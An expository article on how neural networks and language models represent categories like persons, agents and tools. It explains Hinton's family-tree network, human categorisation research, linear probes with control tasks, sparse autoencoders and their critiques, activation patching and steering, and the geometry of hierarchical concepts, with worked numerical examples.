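# How neural networks represent agents, persons and objects

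## What would it mean for a network to have a category?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strength of its connections, and passes on a result. Engineers set a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths (the weights) until the errors are small. Nobody specifies what a person, an animal or a hammer is. Yet a trained language model will usually write that the carpenter sighed and the hammer rusted, and seldom the reverse. A category is a class of items that people or a model treat alike in some respect, and the model behaves, at least there, as if it had one category for persons and another for things. Whether it has such categories in any stronger sense depends on what happens between the input and the output.

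### From text to activations

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. Every layer then adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

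$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ holds the lists for all the tokens as they leave the previous layer. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others and adds a weighted mixture of their information. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Because every step is an addition, the activation at any layer equals the original list plus everything the layers so far have added.

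The model looks up the same list of numbers for "duck" whether the word refers to a bird or a bath toy. In "the rubber duck", attention can bring information from "rubber" to the position of "duck", and from that layer on the activation there can differ from the one in "the hungry duck". The weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for every text. At the end, it turns the last activation into a probability for each possible next token. If a model has a category of living things, that category must affect these computations somewhere.

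### One unit or many

The simplest arrangement would give each category a number of its own. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a code local if it assigns one unit to each entity. In a distributed code each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A local code is one form of explicit representation, in which a category has its own symbol or unit that other processes can read directly. (Neuroscientists often use "explicit" more loosely, for any information that one further step of processing can recover, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out in a review of what several disciplines mean by "representation".)

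Local codes are easier to understand, but distributed codes automatically generalize new facts to similar things. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a distributed code, this changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern overlaps with it, the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further corrections remove the association with liking onions from the part of the pattern that all apes share and leave it on the part specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, learning about chimpanzees doesn't affect the gorilla unit until an additional process spreads activity from one unit to its neighbours. The drawback of a distributed code is that no one can point to where the fact about chimpanzees is stored,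 because each connection helps to store many facts.

That argument assumes that somebody has already given chimpanzees and gorillas similar patterns. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to show that a network can learn suitable patterns through training alone. He invented two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with family trees of identical shape. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) give 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relation and whoever stands in that relation to the person. For example, Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer. The network received the first person and the relation and had to produce the rest.

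Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe the same network more briefly. One group of 24 input units stands for the people and another group of 12 for the relations, with a single unit switched on in each. The 24 feed into 6 units and the 12 feed into another 6. Both sets of six feed 12 central units, which feed 6 more, which feed 24 output units, one per person. Each unit $j$ computes

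$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_j}}$$

where $y_i$ is the output of a unit below and $w_{ji}$ the weight of the connection, so that every output lies between 0 and 1. The input code is uninformative on purpose. With one unit per person, Colin resembles his sister Charlotte no more than he resembles an Italian grandmother, and anything that people have in common has to emerge in the six units above.

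Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 passes, adjusting every weight on each pass to reduce the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs. By the end, the output units for the right answers had activities above 0.8 and all the others were below 0.2. He then inspected the weights leading into the six-unit code for persons. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored that difference, so an English person and the Italian in the same place on the other tree had nearly the same code. Unit 2 represented the generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 represented the branch of the family. Hinton had not given the network any of these properties, and no single fact in the training set states them.

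None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He reasoned that each of the twelve relation words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six units for relations served only to predict the sex of the answer. He thought that including a word like "spouse" would have pushed the network harder during training to encode the first person's sex. A network can therefore lack a distinction that seems basic to people if its task doesn't require it.

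Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, in two training runs that started from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced these results, because in training the first person in each test fact had only appeared with other answers. But eight test answers are few, and the network generalised poorly when later researchers withheld many more facts. The units are also legible partly because Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, which he did to make the weights easier to interpret.

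The representation is also less purely distributed than its reputation suggests. Colin is represented by a pattern over six units, but one unit is almost dedicated to "Italian". The same code can thus be distributed for persons and nearly local for a property of persons. In larger networks, units rarely match properties this closely. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions a unit in an image network that responded to a mixture of cats and cars. One proposed cause is superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. According to *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), it is still an open question whether some single units nonetheless stand for single concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, judges the evidence that they do to be very weak.

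Hinton proposed describing a unit by the people for whom it is active, which avoids the question of whether his network really understood what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and a good code is one whose divisions help to state the regularities of the domain. But units can be half active, as unit 2 was for the middle generation, and Hinton conceded in a footnote that sets with no borderline cases were only a useful idealisation.

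### How people categorise

Human categories have borderline cases too. The oldest account treats a category as a definition, so that anything meeting certain conditions is a bird, and all birds are equally birds. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. They judge dogs to be better examples of mammals than dolphins are, for instance. The better examples, which psychologists call more typical, tend to share the most features with other members. Prototype theories explain typicality by supposing that people compare an item with a prototype, a summary of the category's usual features. In the version of Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), an item counts as a member if its similarity to the prototype passes a threshold. Both the prototype that comes to mind and the threshold can vary from one occasion to the next,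 so people change their minds about borderline items. Exemplar theories suppose instead that people compare a new item with particular examples they remember. Both kinds of theory predict that some members will be more typical than others, so finding this pattern in a person or a network does not show which theory is right.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale" (*Ad hoc categories*, 1983). These categories are not well established in memory and do not follow the way features cluster in the world, yet their typicality gradients are as marked as those of fruit or furniture. Members can even be judged by a feature that hardly any of them has, such as zero calories for foods to eat on a diet (*Ad Hoc Categories*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). When Barsalou asked American undergraduates to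 rate examples from the point of view of, say, a French person or a housewife, the gradients for the same categories changed. In 1987 he concluded that stable concepts in long-term memory are a fiction and that people put a concept together when they need one. A transformer would fit this account rather well, because it computes a new activation for every sentence.

Agreement between people is also lower than the early work suggested. According to notes on Barsalou's 1987 paper on the blog Academic Logbook (2012), a second-hand source, two individuals' typicality judgements correlate at about .5 on average, and earlier studies got figures of around .9 by comparing group averages. Still, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) cites a range of studies in which people agree with their own earlier answers substantially more than with anyone else's, which is hard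 to explain if nothing lasting produces the answers. It also reports that people agree more on the definition of a middle-level concept such as "apple" than on that of a broad one such as "fruit". "Agent" and "object" are broader still, so a model's category of agents may differ from one person's no more than another person's does.

### Agents, persons, objects and tools

Everyday examples make these categories hard to tell apart. A nurse is a living being, an agent and a person, while a spanner is an object and a tool. A network that separates nurses from spanners could be relying on any of these distinctions, or on a cruder one, such as which words tend to follow "she". Harder cases fit some of these categories but not the others that usually go with them.

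A living being is an organism, including oak trees and mushrooms. An agent is something that acts on goals or intentions. Baker and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include rats and self-driving cars, since a system needs only some simple goals and the ability to act. By that definition, a robot that steers around furniture to clean a floor is an agent and, at least to its owner, also a tool, though it is not alive.

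The word "person" has a different criterion. It applies to someone whom others can wrong and can hold responsible. A corporation pursues goals, signs contracts and appears in court, and the law calls it a person for such purposes, but few speakers would call it a person in everyday conversation. A fetus, by contrast, is alive and human on anyone's account, but people who agree about all the biology still disagree about whether it is a person.

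An object, as opposed to an agent, is a bounded thing without goals of its own. A puppet is an object, but its audience follows what it wants and whom it fears, and calls it "he". Animacy, the distinction in language and thought between living or intentional beings and things, therefore does not always follow biology. A tool is an object that someone uses for a purpose, and the use may matter more than the object. A stone becomes a hammer when someone uses it to drive in a tent peg. In this respect, the category "tool" is more like "things to sell at a garage sale" than "bird". A sheepdog does a job for the shepherd, as a tool might, but is still a living agent.

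### Three tests

Researchers can easily claim that a network has a category when the evidence doesn't establish it. Räz discusses an image network that researchers trained to label scenes. One of its units became active for the parts of pictures that showed aeroplanes, although no one had trained it to recognise them. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the concept while learning to tell hangars and airfields apart. But the unit might be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which the people looking at the pictures label "airplane".

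The first test is whether someone can read the category from the activations. In the loosest sense of "represent" that Baker and colleagues distinguish, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but only a complicated procedure could extract it. Researchers therefore usually require that a simple calculation, such as a weighted sum of the activations, be able to extract the category.

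That reading must also hold for new items and new wordings, or it may be just a memorised list. If a researcher fits it on nurses, dogs, spanners and chairs, it should sort plumbers and ladders correctly, and it should still find the plumber in "the man who fixed our sink". The researcher must decide beforehand what counts as correct. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. One could say that it represents faces and misclassifies outlets, or that it represents "face or outlet" and makes no errors. The choice depends on what one takes the area's task to be, and the same choice arises for a network that groups puppets with people.

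The last test is whether the model's behaviour depends on the category. In Freiesleben's definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. In a well-known precedent from neuroscience, researchers altered activity in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains and changed the monkeys' judgements of which way a field of dots was moving. Baker and colleagues do not think every use of the term "representation" must meet this standard, since the weaker senses serve other kinds of research. But some information that is easy to read from a model has no effect on its behaviour, so reading it off is not enough to show that the model uses a category. Barez and colleagues also warn that a structure found for a concept may be only one of several in the same network, so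 behaviour could survive its removal even if the model uses the concept.

Hinton's network does well on the first test and gets seven of eight answers right on the second. He did not report switching off unit 1 to see whether the network then confused the English with the Italians. That experiment was hardly necessary, because all information about the first person's identity must pass through those six units to reach the output, and unit 1 carries most of the information about nationality. A transformer has no such bottleneck. Its layers write into lists that can be thousands of numbers long, and a category that someone can read from those lists may or may not affect the next word.

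## How do researchers find a category in a network's activations?

A researcher who suspects that a language model separates persons from tools can collect words for both, record the model's activations for them and look for a difference. Researchers can also start without a particular category in mind, by breaking the activations into pieces and checking what each piece responds to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, calls the first approach "concept-based interpretability" and the second "reverse engineering". With either approach, reading activations can show at most that a category is present and that it extends to new items. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on the category, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

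### Distances and directions

Imagine a network whose activations hold only two numbers, x and y, and eight words with these activations:

| Person | (x, y) | 0.8x + 0.6y | Tool | (x, y) | 0.8x + 0.6y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (4, 3) | 5.0 | chisel | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| teacher | (6, 3) | 6.6 | spanner | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| doctor | (5, 4) | 6.4 | pliers | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| farmer | (5, 2) | 5.2 | trowel | (1, −1) | 0.2 |

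The eight words form 28 pairs. The largest distance within a category is 2, and the smallest distance between a person and a tool is about 3.6. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, uses only such distances. The researcher lists the distance for every pair, lists values for the same pairs from another source, and calculates how strongly the two lists correlate. The second list might contain people's ratings of how different the words are in meaning, or it might express a hypothesis, with 0 for two words of the same category and 1 for a person and a tool. Because the method doesn't match individual units, it can compare a network with a person or a brain.

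This method gives no rule for sorting a ninth word, so on its own it can meet only the first test of having a category, and only loosely. In a real network, the distances also reflect everything else that distinguishes the words. If the category accounts for a small share of the differences, the correlation can be low even though a weighted sum would separate persons from tools perfectly.

The simplest way to get a rule is to subtract one group's average from the other's. The persons average (5, 3) and the tools (1, 0), so the difference of class means is

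$$d = \bar h_{\text{person}} - \bar h_{\text{tool}} = (5,3) - (1,0) = (4,3)$$

This vector has length 5, and dividing it by its length gives (0.8, 0.6). For an activation (x, y), the projection 0.8x + 0.6y measures how far the activation lies along the direction from tools to persons. The persons average 5.8 on this scale and the tools 0.8, so the midpoint is 3.3. A ninth word, "plumber", has the activation (4, 2). Its projection is 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4, which is above the midpoint, so the rule classifies it as a person.

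That looks like a success on the second test as well, but word frequency could explain it, because the four words for persons are all common and the four words for tools are all rarer. A direction that tracked only how often a word occurs in text could produce the same eight activations and the same d. The rule could also classify "plumber" the same way, since that word is rarer than "doctor" and more common than "trowel". Adding more common words for persons and rarer words for tools would not help. The researcher needs a rare word for a person, such as "glazier", and a common word for a tool, such as "knife". If "glazier" lands above 3.3 and "knife" below it, frequency can't be the explanation, though some other property that goes with being a person still could be.

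Some real datasets contain confounds like this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's and found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Because researchers usually read the activation at the last token, a classifier can score well on this dataset by detecting full stops.

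### Linear probes and control tasks

The difference of means takes no account of how much each number varies within the groups. A linear probe does, because a fitting procedure chooses its weights. The usual kind is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation h into a probability:

$$p(\text{person} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. With w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3.3, "plumber" gets a weighted sum of 1.1 and a probability of 0.75. A fitted probe finds its own weights by making the following quantity as small as possible over the training items, with y = 1 for persons and y = 0 for tools:

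$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the right answer. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ.

The freedom to choose a linear probe's weights is also the method's weakness, because it lets the probe fit arbitrary labels. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, has 2,304 numbers in each activation. A linear probe in a space of that size can perfectly separate any 2,305 points, however they are labeled, unless the points line up in a special way. A perfect score on eight training words, or even a thousand, is therefore no evidence that the network represents a category.

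Testing on new sentences doesn't fully solve this, because the same words come up again. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "nurse" and "trowel" might both be A, and "doctor" and "spanner" both B. Because the labels are random, the network can't have learned them, so a probe can get them right in new sentences only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95 per cent on persons and tools and 90 per cent on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorisation. When they probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of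 speech, small neural network probes were about as accurate as linear ones on the real task but far less selective.

Control tasks catch memorising, but they don't catch confounds. If the direction in the example tracks word frequency, a probe for it can be perfectly selective, since frequency really is in the activations. A selective probe that also sorts new words, with frequency and similar properties balanced, does meet the second test, at least for texts like those in the experiment. (Some probes stop working as a conversation goes on.)

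Even this probe may detect a difference that the network does not use. Suppose that the next layer responds only to the quantity 3x − 4y, which averages 3 for both persons and tools. Moving a word any distance along (4, 3) does not change this quantity, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The probe sorts persons from tools without error, but the difference it detects has no effect on what the network does afterwards. Such information can be present in activations as a by-product of the words themselves or of some other calculation.

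### More features than dimensions

Probes and class means also require the researcher to name the category first. One could instead inspect the network's units one by one, but many units respond to several unrelated things, like the one for cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition. If every property that a model keeps track of needed a direction at right angles to all the others, an activation of 2,304 numbers would have room for 2,304 properties. Directions that are only nearly at right angles are far more plentiful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

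$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where the f's are directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the strengths a are zero for any one input.

A network can represent three properties in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto its direction gives 1. Projecting onto either of the other directions gives −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. If two properties are present, each with strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero. The scheme works as long as few properties occur together, which is a fair assumption for text because a sentence usually covers few topics.

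Standard ways of simplifying data can't undo superposition, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they return no more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list z of mostly zero entries and then rebuilds the activation from that list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

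$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder (the left-hand equation) computes how active each feature is, and σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term grows with the error in the rebuilt activation, and its second grows with the total activity in z, so most entries end up at zero. Newer versions limit the number of active entries directly. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

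Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels for categories such as persons or tools. They then collect the texts on which one of its features is most active, and usually have a language model describe what those texts share. These descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Still, if one feature out of 73,728 were active for nurses, plumbers and farmers but inactive for chisels, it would suggest a category that the researcher had not imposed.

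Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one, because an autoencoder can miss categories that the network represents. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts have one. An autoencoder with more features may also split one category among several of them. Autoencoders also lose some of the information in the activations. When researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

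### Do sparse autoencoders find what the model has learned?

If autoencoder features match the concepts a model has learned, a probe trained on those features should outperform one trained on raw activations, especially when data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded activations at the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For the autoencoder probe, they calculated how much each feature's mean activation differed between the two classes, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five methods that used raw activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network.

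Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose one method for each of 113 tasks, because choosing by test score would have favoured whichever side had more variants. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe in 14 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without these probes. Including the probes also brought no gain when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. When they corrupted the labels or altered the test texts, the autoencoder probe did worse on average than logistic regression.

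One of the altered tests shows that a feature can fail to carry over to new wordings. The researchers score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. It responded to the English words but hardly at all to words for the same room in other languages.

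An earlier study had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible reason. Autoencoder probes that used features at the last token beat the ordinary probes 2.2 per cent of the time. When they used each feature's maximum over the whole text instead, this rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

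Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but defend sparse autoencoders as a way to find concepts that nobody has named. They argue that the results concern tasks in which someone names the concept beforehand. They expect an ordinary probe to do better on known concepts, because the activation an autoencoder rebuilds contains less information than the original. As examples of success, they cite work that used autoencoder features to find out what makes people click on headlines, and work that traced which concepts a model represents while it does addition or completes a poem. By their argument, an ordinary probe is the better choice for studying persons and tools, while autoencoders are suited to the more open task of finding out whether a model divides things up in some way that no one thought to test.

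For that task, though, researchers need to know that the features come from what the model has learned, and other experiments call this into question. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies have learned nothing and can't predict text. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the feature and then used it to judge which marked words really activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained ones. In a further control, which gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores dropped to nearly chance.

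A random network still gives the same word the same starting activation each time, so some of the pattern in the text survives. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. They argue that a high interpretability score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something a trained model learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A feature that responds only to "nurse" could come from a network that has learned nothing, but one that responds to "nurse", "plumber" and "the man who fixed our sink" would be much harder to explain that way.

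Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Features from these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after normal training. When a probe could use only one feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. These results somewhat overstate how well random directions perform, because the most successful version let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent after full training.

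Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Each of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

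*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of the six standard measures of autoencoder quality fail basic checks. On some settings, both gave an autoencoder lower scores the longer it had trained. The most reliable measure was probing on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that could hardly distinguish close variants of one design. Features also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that when an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B was trained several times from different random starts, the versions shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A single feature that appears to represent persons is therefore a hypothesis about the model, which researchers need to test with other words, other training runs and interventions.

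### Changing the activations

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. Suppose that the model prefers "sighed" to "rusted" after "The farmer", and the reverse after "The trowel". The researcher records the activation for "farmer" at one layer, runs the model on "The trowel", puts the recorded activation in place of the one for "trowel", and lets the remaining layers continue. A convenient measure is the model's raw score for "sighed" minus its raw score for "rusted". If this is 3 in the farmer run, −2 in the trowel run and 2 after the patch, then the patch has transferred

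$$\frac{2-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.8$$

of the difference. By repeating this for other layers and positions, researchers can locate where the relevant information passes. Some go on to look for a circuit, a small set of parts that produces the behaviour alone.

Patching a whole activation transfers everything that distinguishes "farmer" from "trowel", including how common the words are. A narrower patch changes only the position along the direction from tools to persons. In the worked example, the projection is 5.2 for "farmer" and 0.2 for "trowel", so the researcher adds 5 times (0.8, 0.6), or (4, 3), to the activation for "trowel". With only two dimensions, the result is exactly the activation for "farmer". In a real network, the two activations would still differ in many other ways.

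Steering adds such a vector without a second run. The researcher picks a strength α and replaces h with h + αd while the model generates text. If the model then writes about trowels that sigh and remember, its output depends on something along that direction. If the next layer responds only to 3x − 4y, the output doesn't change, which means the probe had found information that the model doesn't use. With α = 10, the activation for "trowel" moves to (41, 29), far from any point that the network reaches by itself, so the resulting text shows little about how the model normally works. Adding a random vector of the same length provides a useful comparison.

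Steering shows that a direction can affect the output. To test whether the model relies on that direction for a given text, researchers remove it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for autoencoder features whose directions, judging by the model's weights, should promote a coherent group of words. They set each feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the raw score of the feature's top word. For comparison, they removed a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no such group of words. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. So some features contribute to the next word, but Liu and Deng selected these features for their links to particular words, which are narrower than a category of persons.

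Even a precise edit doesn't prove that the edited features are ones the model itself uses. One benchmark edits "Paris" by copying in feature values from "Tokyo", using a training procedure to select which values to copy. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but its other answers, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on this benchmark and normal ones 0.72, presumably because a selection from tens of thousands of directions can produce the edit even if no single direction is meaningful.

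Steering with autoencoder features has a mixed record as a way of controlling a model. Peng and colleagues describe a large comparison in which asking for a concept in the prompt worked better, as did further training. For testing whether a model uses a category, it matters more whether steering changes the output in the predicted way, and the answer depends on what researchers count as that change. For example, He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests and counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a direction that only made the models more apologetic would have scored just as well.

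## What shape does a category have in activation space?

The most common answer is that a category is a direction, so that moving an activation along it makes the activation more or less person-like. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, but at least three different claims go by that name. The oldest concerns differences between word vectors. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a single vector captures the change. A second claim is that a linear probe can read a property from the activations, and a third is that adding a vector to the activations changes that property in the output.

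One of these claims can be true without the others, because a probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make the claim about adding vectors stricter by requiring that the vector change the intended property and leave unrelated ones alone. Their earlier work had connected the three claims for contrasts with natural word pairs, such as male and female. But "animal" has no such pairs, since no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal.

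### Animal, mammal, dog

A language model ends by comparing its last activation h with a fixed vector g for each word in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. The probability of word y is

$$P(y \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,h \cdot g_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,h \cdot g_{y'}}}$$

The log odds of "dog" against "robin" are therefore h · (g_dog − g_robin), and adding a vector v to h changes them by v · (g_dog − g_robin). If v makes animals more likely without favouring any animal over another, this change must be zero for any two animals, so v must have the same dot product with the vector g of every animal word. By the same reasoning, v must have the same dot product with every other word's vector, and a suitable choice of origin makes that dot product zero. Park and colleagues also choose the length of v so that its dot product with each animal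 word's vector equals the square of that length.

In a small invented example that meets these conditions exactly, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 1, 1) for dog, with squared lengths of 1, 2 and 3.

| Word | Word vector g | g · animal | g · mammal | g · dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | (1, 1, −2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| robin | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
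| spanner | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector because their dot product is 0. Dog minus mammal is (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the mammal vector for the same reason. Park and colleagues prove that these right angles must occur whenever such vectors exist. Being a mammal adds something to being an animal, but it doesn't make a thing more of an animal. Adding the animal vector to h raises the raw scores of "dog", "cat" and "robin" by 1 each, so the odds among them stay the same. Adding (0, 1, 0) raises "dog" and "cat" by 1 and lowers "robin" by 1.

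Taken literally, the theory gives "cat" and "dog" exactly the same value for being an animal. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only an approximate version of this, in which the values for animal words scatter narrowly around a single number and those for other words around zero.

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as the shape formed by the vector for each alternative and all the points between them. Two alternatives give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. These flat-sided shapes are called polytopes. Park and colleagues show that the polytope is a simplex, meaning that its corners are affinely independent (no corner can be written as a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), provided that activations exist that give the alternatives any chosen probabilities.

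They tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each one, they estimated a vector from 70 per cent of the words and measured the remaining 30 per cent along it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also dropped to about 0. So for single words out of context, a category's vector also works for members that weren't used to estimate it.

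Park and colleagues also added category differences to the last activation. Adding the difference between plant and animal changed the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, a factor of about 170. The log-odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs of words. The experiment doesn't show whether earlier layers use the category, because the change at the last step depends only on the added vector and the two word vectors, and one can calculate it without running the model.

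### Would any set of words do?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes would appear almost anywhere. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues also whiten the space, rescaling it so that the word vectors spread equally in every direction, which pushes the vectors even closer to right angles.

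For example, the words in the nonsense category {dog, sandwich, running} could have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The category's vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its dot product with "dog" is ⅓ and its squared length is also ⅓, so "dog" minus the category is at right angles to the category, as the theorem requires for mammals and animals. The critique's own example uses the sum of the vectors, which doesn't give a right angle, but its argument works with the average. The critique reports the same geometry for nonsense categories and for untrained word vectors.

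In reply to this kind of criticism, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. He disputed one example, in which joy and sadness had seemed to fit the pattern. When he estimated vectors for both, the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two was 0.68, whereas a right angle would give 0. The new baselines confirmed part of the objection, because the right angles remained even with shuffled word vectors, as long as the parent's word list contained all of the child's. When the researchers then drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, the cosine stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but became clearly negative with the shuffled ones.

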